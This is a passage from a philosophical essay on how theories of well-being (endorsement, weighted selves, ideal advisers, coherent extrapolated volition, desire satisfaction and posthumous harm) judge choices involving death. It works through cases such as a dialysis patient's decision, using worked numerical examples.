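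The requirement also blocks changes that look like improvements. If a cruel man would despise a kinder version of himself, becoming kind fails the test, while staying cruel passes because he approves of cruelty both now and later. Giang's small change could also be the first of many slight moves towards frivolity. The selves before and after each move might both approve of it, even as the changes add up to someone the original Giang would have found contemptible.

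A person who dies has no later self to approve of the death. If both the earlier and later selves must approve, death can never pass the test, even for a patient in agony who has wanted to die for years. If only the selves who exist must approve, her earlier approval is enough, and the test no longer protects her from a decision that a later self would have condemned. Birth has the opposite problem because there is no earlier self. No birth could pass if both selves had to approve, but if the child's later approval is enough, the fourteen-year-old can once again justify conceiving by predicting that her child will be glad to be alive.

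Not every earlier attitude should have a veto. A child who hates olives has no complaint against the adult who enjoys them because, on Parfit's distinction, the child's wish to avoid olives is conditional on still disliking them. The case of the two desserts is persuasive partly because it involves only tastes, which are usually conditional in this way. But the campaigner's concern for prisoners is an ideal, and she wants to go on helping them even if she later stops caring.

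Moreno makes a related point against the diagonal view. A young man who loves grapes may know that he will dislike them when he is old. He would enjoy grapes now but doesn't care whether his older self has any, so letting each self judge its own time is harmless. If he does care what happens in his old age, Moreno sees no reason to ignore that attitude merely because he holds it earlier. The campaigner's −6 reflects this kind of attitude towards her later life. Bykvist would count it towards the value of her life as a whole, but not towards how well off the gardener is while she gardens.

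An unconditional desire might still lose its authority once a person gives it up. Pettigrew quotes Parfit, who when young most wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to be one, which he did. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to base a decision partly on what he wanted ten years ago, and few people would tell the middle-aged Parfit to write poems. A dead person's desires are also in the past, but she never gave them up. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, argues that even if people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about, the effect of posthumous events on their desires may still matter. The campaigner is somewhere in between, because she lost her ideal to the drug rather than by reconsidering and rejecting it.

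### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew gives earlier and later selves a share in the decision instead of a veto. A person, on this proposal, is rather like a company whose members are her selves at different times, with the present self as its temporary chief executive. To rate an outcome *s*, Pettigrew takes a weighted average of how all the selves in that outcome would rate it:

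U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

Here U₁(s) is the first self's rating of the outcome and α₁ is the weight that self receives. The weights cannot be negative, and within each outcome they add up to 1. When an option's results are uncertain, the present self's probabilities apply.

If the selves before and after the drug each get half the weight, the drugged life scores 1.5 again. It comes out ahead only if the gardener gets more than 13/15 of the weight, or about 87%. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves more closely connected with the present one, for instance by shared memories and values. The gardener shares few of the campaigner's values, so her enthusiasm counts for less. This handles the contented successor better than the diagonal view does, because the more thoroughly a drug changed the campaigner, the less weight her successor's approval would carry.

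The drawback is that people with bad values get the same protection. Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* compares two people making binding decisions about their pensions. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that once retired he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Fernanda now prefers the portraits but will later prefer charity. If closeness to the present self determines how much weight each self's values get, Fernanda should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better.

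Pettigrew's theory permits this, since its only rational constraint on the weights is that they add up to 1. But then an admirer of the campaigner and a neighbour who thinks she is a fanatic can choose different weights and reach opposite verdicts about the drug. They disagree about whose values are better, a question that an account based on her own endorsement was supposed to leave to her.

Past selves can also earn weight for their values by making sacrifices. Pettigrew describes Roshni, whose grandmother worked long hours in manual jobs and gave up her own interests for her family's education. Roshni knows that her grandmother, who has died, wanted her to go to university, and it seems reasonable for Roshni to take that wish into account. Pettigrew extends this to Blandine, who prepared for years to be a musician, suddenly lost interest, and now wants to study physics. Someone could object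 that Blandine abandoned her old values, while the grandmother died with hers. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's earlier selves never changed their minds either, because they still held their values when they ceased to exist and later selves replaced them.

Pettigrew argues that people can have an obligation to give weight to past selves whose sacrifices have justly benefited them. If the gardener lives on the campaigner's savings, perhaps she should send some of the money to a prisoners' charity. But she would have that obligation after the change, and it would not settle whether the change was good for her.

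Death causes a technical problem for the weights. Pettigrew assumes that every outcome contains the same number of selves, and lists this among the simplifying assumptions that a complete theory would have to drop. A patient who dies early has fewer selves than one who lives longer. Suppose that her present self rates a longer life at 6 and a shorter one at 5. If she lives, her later self will rate the longer life at 3 and the shorter one at 0. With equal weights, the longer life scores 4.5. Only the present self exists in the shorter life, so if she receives all the weight there, it scores 5. The shorter life therefore scores higher, although both selves prefer the longer one.

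The missing self could instead keep half the weight and count as zero. The shorter life then scores 2.5 and living scores higher, but no self ever gave that rating of zero. For a person who never exists, there are no selves to assign weights to.

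## Judging by what a fully informed person would want

The dialysis patient may want to stop treatment because she thinks it will grow steadily more painful. If she is wrong, her desire is a poor guide to what is good for her. Informed-desire accounts correct for such mistakes by appealing to what she would want if she knew the facts. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two other examples. A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it, though he would love it if he tried it.

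These accounts look promising for choices about death because the informed person is imaginary, so she doesn't have to be alive in the outcome she judges.

### From wanting to advising

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave an early version of this view, in which a person's good is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw and could fully imagine the consequences of every course open to them. Richard Brandt developed the idea in 1979, arguing that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy.

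Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, explains where Sidgwick's formula goes wrong. A fully informed person never wants more information, but learning something can be good for an ordinary person. The fully informed person may also have a refined palate and value an expensive wine that her ordinary self can't tell from a cheap one. Becoming fully informed has made her a different kind of person, so what is good for her may not be good for her ordinary self.

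Peter Railton's solution, in two 1986 papers, was to ask the informed person for advice. If A is the actual person, A+ is the same person with complete knowledge of herself and her circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination and no faults in her reasoning about means and ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if she were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for herself. A+ can then recommend the cheap wine and tell A to ask the doctor questions whose answers A+ already knows.

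Sobel calls a reason *fragile* if A has it but A+ has lost it by becoming informed. Suppose people are glad to have tried a certain taste once but never want it again. A+ has tried it, so she has no reason to seek it out, but she can still recommend it to A.

Railton's question needs adjusting because A+ might want A to want something only for its side effects. For example, A+ might want the patient to want to run a marathon that she will never run, because the training would do her good. Sobel therefore suggests asking what kind of life A+ wants A to have. That wording also suits a choice between a longer life and a shorter one.

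### An adviser who need not survive

In the attitude grid, the patient's row was blank for the time after her death. Her adviser can supply a complete row. The adviser is the patient as she is when she makes the choice, but with her errors corrected, and she compares a life on dialysis with a life that ends in a few weeks. Similarly, the adviser of the man who dies in his sleep at 50 can compare fifty years of life with eighty on his behalf, even if the man never thought about dying at 50.

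Information is of limited help here. Sobel thinks the point of informing someone is to give her what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of what each option would be like. Without it, she wants the option as she falsely imagines it. The patient's adviser can know what the patient's fifth year on dialysis would feel like. But being dead would not feel like anything, so the adviser has nothing to forecast beyond the patient's last weeks. She can only know in detail what the patient would miss. Her rating of death has to come from how much she cares about that, and she gets that concern from the patient.

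Someone who never exists has no values to consult. A+ is a fully informed version of an existing person, so if a couple have no child, there is nobody to improve. One could idealise the child they might have had, or imagine a guardian angel who chooses for her, but one would still have to explain where the angel's values come from.

A person whose values would change has more than one fully informed adviser. The campaigner has one before she takes the drug, and the gardener she becomes has another. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable, partly because a person's informed selves at different ages may disagree. Choosing the adviser from one particular age seems arbitrary. Combining the advisers requires weights, and Pettigrew's theory lets people choose almost any weights.

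### Better off dead

Sobel also objects that an idealised self, having known a level of understanding and experience far above anything human, might conclude that someone as limited as her ordinary self would be better off dead. People sometimes say the same about themselves when they imagine an accident leaving them with severe brain damage.

Death is sometimes better for a person, so the adviser isn't necessarily mistaken if she recommends it. The worry is that she might reject the ordinary person's life, even if it is a good one, only because it falls so far short of her own.

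The adviser would have to make a particular error to get from that shortfall to a preference for death. Suppose she rates her own life at 100, the patient's life on dialysis at 10 and death at 0. Compared with her own life, dialysis is a loss of 90 and death is a loss of 100, so dialysis ranks higher however heavily she weighs losses. The error is to count the limited life as a terrible loss and death as no loss at all, perhaps because nobody would be left to feel it. The regret test made death look good in the same way when it treated the patient's blank row as a row of zeros.

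An adviser might reject the limited life without making this error. If she valued intellect above everything else, she might sincerely rate a life without her own intellect below zero, even with the arithmetic done correctly.

### When imagining the adviser changes the facts

A different mistake, the *conditional fallacy*, can also produce a recommendation to die. Many theories define what is good for someone, or what she has reason to do, by what she would want in imagined conditions. They commit the fallacy if bringing about those conditions would change what is good for her.

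Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, describes an extreme introvert who has seen nobody for a very long time and is lonely. She has an excellent reason to call an old friend who is in town, but any conversation exhausts her for weeks. On the philosopher Kate Manne's view, which Hyun criticises, she has a reason to call only if she would feel some motivation to do so after talking it over with an ideal adviser. After that talk she would want no more company, so the view implies that she has no reason to call her friend, even though the talk never happened.

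Railton's A+ only forms wishes about A and never has to meet her, which avoids cases like this one. But *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes a case in which the problem comes back. A man's strongest desire is never to become less intelligent than he has been, and if that ever happens he wants to die. So far it has not happened.

The man's adviser has full information and reasons perfectly about means, but neither need remove the man's desire to die if his mind declines catastrophically, so suppose that the adviser shares it. Railton asks what the adviser would want if he were in the man's actual condition. Because the adviser is vastly more intelligent than the man, being in that condition would be a catastrophic decline for him, so he would want to die. Railton's account then implies that death is good for a healthy man who has lost nothing, even though the decline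 happens only in the thought experiment.

Harman suggested keeping the desire attached to the actual man, so that the adviser wants only that the man never become less intelligent than the man is now. The post's author prefers a different fix, in which the adviser supposes that he is and always has been the actual man, and asks what he wants on that supposition. The adviser then has no former brilliance to lose. A reader objected that the man's condition includes not being an ideal adviser, so it is unclear what the adviser should imagine. The author replied that people can use what they know while setting aside the fact that they know it, much as children do when they pretend to be someone else.

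In the general remedy Suikkanen describes, the idealised person forms desires about the actual world, where the real person is unchanged, so idealising her cannot alter the situation she is judging. The remedy would not help a man who really had developed dementia. His wish to die would then apply to his own decline, and an adviser who repeated it would commit no fallacy.

### Whether the adviser speaks for the person

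Even if the adviser reasons without error, the patient may wonder why she should listen. Connie Rosati raised this question in a 1995 article, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. To understand how much a tactless woman hurts her friends, her adviser has to empathise with them. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants. She is like someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary version of herself, obsessed with chocolate, wants her to order the chocolate pie. The woman might say that the fully informed person is not really her.

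A patient who wants to live could say the same about an adviser who wants her to die. She would also have more to lose by being wrong, since the person who hates chocolate can test the advice by tasting some.

Several philosophers have defended the adviser. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for the premise that a person must be able to care about whatever is good for her, and concludes that none succeeds. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, argues that the adviser is so closely tied to the actual person's psychology that her advice cannot be independent of what might motivate that person. Rosati also objects that these accounts identify a person with her current motivations, and so cannot help her decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are among her motivations.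 The campaigner's adviser would then share her commitment to prisoners, including her wish to keep it.

Rosati also argues that no such adviser could exist. Norlin illustrates this argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. Someone who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no character of her own from which to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such a person leads to vexing problems.

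Sobel's neater example is the first kiss. Nobody could sample every first kiss open to them, because after one, the next would not be a first kiss. An adviser might get round this by living each life with no memory of the others and recovering all the memories at the end. But she might then be unable to see each life as she saw it while living it, and the process might drive her mad. Don Loeb adds that learning enough could take lifetimes, and that her judgments might keep changing as she learned more.

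Mark Murphy defends a simpler theory that uses the desires people actually have, not those of a hypothetical self. A theory of this kind can still correct the patient's mistake about pain. Sobel discusses Donald Hubin's proposal to count only what a person wants for its own sake. If the patient wants to stop dialysis only to avoid severe pain, and dialysis won't cause severe pain, then stopping does not serve the desire that counts. The information corrects her choice of means without any appeal to a hypothetical self. However, this works only for mistakes about means, so it can't help the person who would love pineapple unless he already wants to eat things he would enjoy.

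### An adviser who cares

A+ may not wish A well, even though they are versions of the same person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, compares them with two neighbours. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, his wish reflects his own goals and is no evidence of what is good for the neighbour. Likewise, if an adviser wanted leisure for herself and hard labour for the patient, this would show only that she perversely wished to see the patient suffer.

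Shemmer rejects the obvious solution, which is to require the adviser to be benevolent, as circular. To be benevolent towards someone is to want to promote her welfare, and welfare is what the account is meant to define.

The circularity matters less if one wants only a way of making decisions, since a hospital can ask a patient's devoted sister for advice without first defining welfare. But knowing that an adviser cares does not settle much when the choice is about death. Sobel's adviser could be neither indifferent nor spiteful and still give terrible advice. People who have a suffering dog put down usually love the dog, and an adviser who thought ordinary human life was miserable would recommend death out of kindness.

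### Limiting how far she may be idealised

One could also limit what the adviser knows. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the person's options, and might not apply to one who knows everything the person is *capable* of knowing. Murphy makes a similar observation about theories with modest information requirements. Limiting the adviser's knowledge is also the most direct answer to the "better off dead" objection. An adviser who knows only what the patient could learn has no superhuman life to compare with the patient's, so she has little reason to be appalled by the patient's life, but she can still tell the patient that the pain will not get worse.

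Rosati would let a person's own concerns determine how idealised her adviser should be. As Sobel explains the proposal, an idealised self has authority over someone only if that person, thinking clearly under ordinary conditions, would care about what that self wanted for her. A patient might care what a version of herself who had spent a year on dialysis would want for her, but not what an omniscient version would want. Sobel suspects it is better to define good deliberation independently of what each person happens to care about.

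Shemmer limits the advice rather than the adviser. The adviser may recommend only what she could in principle justify to the person she is advising, or at least to someone that person reasonably trusts. Shemmer imagines an adviser who converts to a religion, which her information permits but does not require, and who wants her actual self to convert too. The actual self has no good reason to follow this advice, but she does have a good reason to accept a warning that her glass contains petrol and not gin, because she already wants to stay alive.

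This restriction excludes a surprising number of grounds for advice. Suppose the adviser prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate because she has tasted it. Her experience gives her no argument to offer someone who lacks that preference, unless vanilla serves a goal that person already has or should have. Similarly, an adviser could have urged Dax Cowart to accept treatment if his pain could be controlled, since he wanted to avoid pain. But she could not have appealed to his later happiness if it depended on interests he acquired only afterwards. Shemmer thinks that such a narrow notion of well-being conflicts with ordinary intuitions, and that we must give up either the intuitions or the desire theory.

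In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) also thinks that the goals used to judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own, and he gives priority to the desires she most strongly identifies with. For the dialysis patient, that would probably mean giving her love for her daughter priority over a passing dread of needles.

Another dispute is whether information may change what the adviser ultimately wants. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* holds that A+ must share A's ultimate aims. If a depressed man wants only to die and does not care about being happy later, his adviser doesn't care about it either, even knowing that he would recover and be very happy. Railton, when asked, allowed that information could change a person's ultimate desires. That might save the depressed man, but it also allows changes that have no rational basis.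 Suppose that learning every fact about snails would, for no intelligible reason, make someone want to count blades of grass. Few people would conclude that counting grass was good for him. Similarly, if vivid knowledge of the whole universe simply destroyed a patient's will to live, it would be hard to believe that this made her death good for her.

Forbidding the adviser from ever recommending death would be a bad solution, because she would then always choose survival, however terrible the life. The regret test had the same flaw when it excluded death.

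### Treating her verdict as evidence

As Sobel points out, Railton wrote that his account merely "tracks" a person's good. On this reading, what the adviser, A+, wants for A shows what is good for A but doesn't make it good.

David Enoch argues that the natural reason to idealise someone's desires is that better-informed desires are more likely to be right about what is good for her. Checking the battery in a watch makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, every reading would be correct and checking would be pointless. Enoch thinks that looking for better-informed desires likewise suggests there is already a fact about what is good for the person, which her desires can get right or wrong.

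Sobel disagrees. The adviser must get the facts right about what each option would be like, but once she has, her desires can still make one option better than another. Sobel compares this with finding someone's favourite ice cream. A careful tester cleans the taster's palate and varies the order of the flavours without assuming that there is a right answer apart from what the taster likes.

If the adviser's verdict is only evidence, one can reject her recommendation to die when it has a bad explanation, such as horror at how much worse the patient's life is than her own. But deciding that her judgment is distorted requires some idea of what she should be judging. Her advice about a career can be checked against other evidence, such as whether people like the patient thrive in it, but the dead provide no comparable evidence for checking a recommendation to die. Anyone who wants to check that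 recommendation therefore needs a separate view about whether and why death is bad for the person who dies.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would model how a person makes decisions, separate what she ultimately values from what she believes, and replace her false beliefs with more accurate ones. If she reaches for a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water, then in the corrected model she chooses water. In the full proposal, the AI does this for humanity as a whole, which may require doing it at least partly for individuals.

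Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author examined whether the objections to ideal advisers also apply to an AI that extrapolates a person's values. They stress that the AI would use extrapolation to find out what is good for people, not to define it, so extrapolation could still be useful despite some errors that would make a definition fail. They consider a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the AI simulates many versions of a person, starting at different times in her life and developing in different ways. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they vote and make trades.

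The parliament lets disagreeing selves reach a decision without any single version having to live every life. But Muehlhauser and his co-author concede that the "better off dead" objection plausibly still applies. Members who had known a far better existence might still be biased against an ordinary one. Most of the testimony would also come from survivors, as with the burn patients who later told interviewers about their treatment. A version of the patient who died next month could offer only the outlook they had by then, while versions who lived on could describe the decades that followed.

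Yudkowsky replied that the objection may rest on a quirk of human judgment. People evaluate outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and a loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. In experiments, such judgments can produce circular preferences, so an AI would have to convert them into consistent ratings of outcomes before using them. The extrapolated self would then no longer regard the ordinary person's life as a loss compared with her own. She would also accurately predict the ordinary person's reactions and recognise that modest improvements could bring that person great joy.

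This is a good reply to an adviser who is merely dismayed by the contrast. But as the earlier numbers showed, weighing losses too heavily cannot by itself rank a life rated 10 below a death rated 0. That ranking comes from treating death as no loss. Rating outcomes directly solves the problem only if death gets a rating too, and Yudkowsky does not explain where that rating would come from.

He is more explicit about people whose values would change. If he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he does not want an AI to treat that prediction as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather have his possible futures judged by his current values, even futures in which he has new desires and satisfies them. On this approach, the gardener's delight would count only as far as the campaigner valued it.

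Another possible reply is that an extrapolated self who found ordinary life unbearable could recommend something better than death. If an AI can work out what the patient would be like with vastly greater knowledge and abilities, perhaps it could give her those abilities. That would be little help to a patient who has to decide about dialysis this week. And someone changed that much might care about very different things, in which case her approval of the change would be open to the same doubts as the gardener's.

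## Desires about what happens after one's death

The dialysis patient's existing desires might provide a rating for death. She wants her daughter to do well, and this desire extends to a future in which she is dead. She also wants to avoid pain, but that desire hardly concerns a time when she can't feel anything. Anyone who uses her desires to compare living with dying first has to work out how her death would affect each desire.

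### Desires that death cancels

The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested that people think of death as bad because it frustrates their desires. But not every desire gives a reason to avoid death. Gorman (2016) gives the example of wanting to keep wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties. Williams calls such desires *conditional*, because they apply only if the person is alive. *Categorical* desires don't depend on being alive in this way, and they give a person a reason to go on living. Someone who badly wants to finish a book has such a reason, because she has to survive to finish it. Williams's example of a person without categorical desires is Elina Makropulos, who has lived so long that nothing she wants gives her a reason to continue.

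*Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views* (2015) describes views on which death is bad for someone to the extent that it thwarts her categorical desires, the ones that give her a reason to stay alive. Some desires are neither categorical nor conditional on being alive. For example, a person may want her ashes scattered at sea, but she wouldn't stay alive for the sake of it. A patient's desire for her daughter to do well gives her a reason to live only if her daughter would do worse without her.

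Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley give a general account of conditional desires. On the usual view, a desire has a single object, such as that it will be sunny tomorrow, and is satisfied if this turns out true and frustrated if it turns out false. McDaniel and Bradley add a second element, the condition under which the desire applies. If the condition fails, the desire is *cancelled*, neither satisfied nor frustrated. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post on their work, repeats their comparison with a conditional bet, which nobody wins or loses if the condition isn't met. A child may want Santa to have a nice Christmas, but Santa's failure to have one doesn't frustrate the desire.

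The post warns against treating too many desires as conditional. Someone who wants tea on condition that there is sugar probably just wants tea with sugar, so a lack of sugar thwarts his desire. As a test, the post suggests asking whether going without the desired object would be bad from the person's own point of view. Dying first would probably thwart the patient's desire to dance at her daughter's wedding, but it would only cancel her desire for comfortable shoes to dance in.

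Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, argues that the usual view doesn't need the idea of cancelled desires. One case seems to require it. Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. It seems wrong to say that eating satisfied his earlier desire. Shaw replies that "satisfied" has several meanings. Tom's desire was satisfied in the sense that what he wanted came true. In another sense, people satisfy hunger only when eating brings it to its normal end, and Tom's hunger had gone before he ate. A pill that erased his hunger wouldn't have satisfied it in that sense either.

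Death resembles the pill. It makes it true that the patient is not in pain, but only by removing the person who wanted to avoid pain. However, Shaw's second sense is designed mainly for appetites, and it doesn't help with the patient's desire for her daughter to succeed. That desire will also have ended by the time her daughter succeeds, yet it doesn't seem to lapse in the way her desire to avoid pain does. McDaniel and Bradley can explain the difference, since only the desire about pain is conditional on her being alive.

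### Adding up five desires

Suppose the patient has the five desires below, with invented strengths. If she stays on dialysis, she will live for another year in some pain and finish her history of her village. Her daughter will qualify as a nurse during that year whether or not her mother is alive. Whenever the patient dies, her family will bury her ashes in the churchyard.

| What she wants | Strength | If she lives another year | If she dies now |
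|---|---|---|---|
| No pain this year | 6 | Frustrated | Cancelled |
| Good novels to read this year | 3 | Satisfied | Cancelled |
| Her daughter to qualify | 8 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| To finish her village history | 5 | Satisfied | Frustrated |
| Her ashes scattered at sea | 2 | Frustrated | Frustrated |

Let a satisfied desire add its strength to the total, a frustrated desire subtract it, and a cancelled desire count for nothing. Living then scores −6 + 3 + 8 + 5 − 2 = 8, and dying scores 8 − 5 − 2 = 1. Treating the two cancelled desires differently changes the second total:

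| Treatment of the cancelled desires | Living | Dying | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count for nothing | 8 | 1 | Living, by 7 |
| Count as satisfied | 8 | 10 | Dying, by 2 |
| Count as frustrated | 8 | −8 | Living, by 16 |

Suppose a woman's desire to be free from pain is worth 6 points and her desire to read novels is worth 3. Counting both desires as satisfied if she dies makes dying look better, because death then gets all 9 points even though she will never read the novels. Counting them as frustrated exaggerates the case for living, because it treats her death as if it left her in pain with nothing to read.

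The usual view, applied literally, makes one mistake of each kind. Once she is dead, it is true that she has no pain and false that she has novels to read, so dying scores 1 + 6 − 3 = 4. This is odd, because the two desires seem to depend on being alive in the same way. The view counts them differently only because one is a desire to avoid something and the other a desire to have something. On this view, someone who wanted only to avoid things could satisfy every desire by dying.

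If cancelled desires count as zero, the novels add 3 points to living and nothing to dying, so they count as a reason to live, although conditional desires aren't supposed to give one. Leaving both conditional desires out of the comparison raises the score for living to 11, against 1 for dying. But then her pain wouldn't count against dialysis even if her desire to avoid it had a strength of 60. That is hard to accept, since severe pain can be a good reason to want to die. A defender of Williams could answer that someone in agony also has an unconditional desire for the pain to stop, even if only death will stop it.

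The comparison with betting supports giving a cancelled conditional desire a value of zero. A gambler prefers winning a bet to having it called off, and having it called off to losing. A reader of the blog post suggested that conditional desires might work the same way, so that having one implies preferring its satisfaction to its cancellation. This seems right for some desires, but someone can want youthful clothes if she reaches ninety without thinking that the clothes would make reaching ninety better. For her, how satisfying the desire compares with its cancellation depends on whether she also wants to be alive at ninety.

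### Whether anyone can harm the dead

Even her unconditional desires count towards her total only if what happens after her death can be good or bad for her. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2026) explains the main argument that it can. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, and who never finds out. If this is bad for him, an event can harm someone without affecting his experience, so the dead's lack of experience doesn't prove that they can't be harmed. A review, *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, describes a related argument that uses the possibility of unfelt harm to support a principle about desire satisfaction.

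But the man in Nagel's example is alive when his friends betray him. According to the *existence requirement*, something can be good or bad for a person only if she exists to receive it. She need not exist when someone causes the harm. A company that dumps toxic waste can harm a child born nearby two years later, because the child exists when he becomes ill. By contrast, the patient no longer exists when her family bury her ashes, and she never will again.

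The philosopher Joel Feinberg first suggested that a person's interests outlive her and that posthumous events harm the interests themselves. He later gave this up because it seemed to treat each interest as "a little person in its own right". In 1984, he and George Pitcher each argued instead that the harm falls on the person while she is still alive. The patient wants her ashes scattered at sea. If her family will bury them, she now has a desire that will be frustrated, and on this view having that desire is bad for her while she has it.

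Critics object that the burial would have to change the past. Heathwood's example of a smoker, Mia, shows why it need not. Mia announces that today's cigarette is her last, but smokes another five years from now. The later cigarette makes her announcement false without causing anything to happen today. The philosopher James Stacey Taylor accepts this point about truth but thinks defenders of posthumous harm still have to show that harm can work the same way. Heathwood thinks they can, since they only need to add that having a frustrated desire is bad for a person.

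On the Pitcher and Feinberg view, one can also calculate how much the burial matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes a common method, which is to subtract a person's welfare if the event doesn't happen from her welfare if it does. If her welfare is 1 when her family bury the ashes and 5 when they scatter them, the burial lowers her welfare by 4 points.

### Which desires concern her

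On Pitcher and Feinberg's view, the daughter's success is also worth 8 points to her dead mother. This resembles Parfit's case of a stranger who recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. Parfit suggests that desire theorists should count only desires about the person's own life. This would exclude the desire about the stranger but probably keep the mother's desire about her own ashes. Her desire about her daughter is a less clear case, because the daughter is a separate person but a large part of her mother's life.

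If the daughter's success doesn't count, living falls from 8 to 0 and dying from 1 to −7. The difference is still 7 because the daughter qualifies either way. But suppose she can qualify only if her mother dies, perhaps because caring for her mother leaves no time to study. If the patient's desire for her daughter's success counts, living scores −8 and dying scores 1, so dying is better for the patient. If it doesn't, living is still better for her by 7, and stopping dialysis is a sacrifice for her daughter's sake.

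Others have proposed different limits. Heathwood mentions the possibility of counting only a person's aims, the things she tries to bring about. The ashes would then count if she had told her family what she wanted. The desire theorist Mark Overvold counts only desires for events that can happen only while the person exists. Her village history would still count, because only she can finish it, but the ashes and her daughter's success would not. Douglas Portmore objects that nobody has given a plausible account of which desires concern a person's own life that would include, for instance, a desire for fame after death. He also argues more generally that no plausible desire theory allows posthumous harm.

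### Requiring the desire and its object to coincide

Desires that change during a person's life give one reason to doubt that people can be harmed after death. Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster on his own fiftieth birthday. Brandt didn't think anyone planning for the boy's welfare needed to consider this desire. If the son no longer wants the ride at fifty, missing it does him no harm.

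*Concurrentism* holds that a person benefits from getting what she wants only if she still wants it when it happens. This rules out posthumous benefits and harms, because the dead no longer want anything.

For the dialysis patient, concurrentism makes living worth −6 + 3 + 8 + 5 = 10. Her wish about her ashes doesn't count, because she will be dead when her family bury them. If she dies now, none of her five desires counts, so leaving her village history unfinished doesn't count as a frustrated desire. Dying therefore scores zero, if having no desires counts as zero rather than undefined. Death can still be worse for her than living, but only because she misses the 10 points that another year would have given her.

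The two views can differ on whether she should continue treatment. If her desire to avoid pain had a strength of 14, the Pitcher and Feinberg view would give living a score of 0 and dying a score of 1, while concurrentism would give living 2 and dying 0. Her daughter's success accounts for most of the change. On the first view, it benefits the patient whether or not she is alive, but on the second, it benefits her only if she is alive and still wants it when it happens. Concurrentism implies that dying the day before her daughter qualifies would deprive her of all 8 points, even if nobody would have told her the news.

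Supporters of posthumous harm can reply that the boy may have wanted the roller coaster ride only if he would still want it at fifty. People don't usually put that condition on their wishes for their funerals. But Heathwood supposes that the boy insisted on the ride even if he later lost interest, and still finds it implausible that missing it would harm him at fifty.

Boonin accepts that a person can be harmed in such a case, but distinguishes two kinds of harm. Frustrating the boy's old desire might make his life as a whole go slightly worse without making his life from fifty onwards go any worse. Another reply is that the dead, unlike the boy, never gave up their desires.

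Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, uses an example to support the distinction between giving up a desire and losing it. Andy first wants his family to read one Maya Angelou poem at his eightieth birthday party, then changes his mind and wants another. A few days before the party, a stroke leaves him unable to have any preference about poetry. It seems his family should read the second poem, because he gave up his desire for the first but merely lost his desire for the second. The same would apply if he had died and they were choosing a poem for his funeral.

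This case is good evidence that later choices should replace earlier ones. It is weaker evidence that reading the second poem benefits Andy, since his family could choose it out of respect for his last decision. Heathwood's roller coaster case points the other way. Even if the boy stopped wanting the ride because he hit his head, rather than because he changed his mind, his childhood wish still doesn't seem to matter on his fiftieth birthday.

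Portmore objects that the difference between giving up a desire and losing it can be arbitrary. Someone might keep changing his mind about which of two poems he wants at his funeral, and happen to die while preferring one. It would be strange if the timing of his death determined which poem was good for him. Portmore also imagines someone who works for years towards a goal and then abandons it because of a sudden infatuation. It is hard to believe that the years of effort no longer count for anything.

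Asker replies that defenders of posthumous harm can require a desire to be stable and long-standing. They also don't have to claim that frustrating an abandoned desire is harmless. To show that posthumous harm exists, they need only some cases in which frustrating a desire is enough to harm someone. This answers Portmore, but it doesn't explain how to add up the patient's desires, because that requires knowing which ones count.

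### When the harm occurs

If burying the ashes does harm the patient, it is natural to ask when. Suppose that she wants them scattered at sea until she dies in March, and her family bury them in May. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, compares several theories that give different answers:

| Theory | When the burial harms her |
|---|---|
| Time of desire | While she has the wish, up to March |
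| Time of object | In May |
| Later time | In May, because the burial comes after the wish |
| Fusion | In both periods taken together, but in neither alone |
| Atemporalism | At no particular time, though it does harm her |
| Concurrentism | Never, because it doesn't harm her |

Pitcher and Feinberg accept the first answer, which places the harm at a time when the patient exists. Choo objects that nobody can receive a benefit before all the conditions for it are met. An academic whose university will grant her tenure next month doesn't have tenure today, even if the decision is certain. By the same reasoning, a burial in May would come too late to harm the patient in February.

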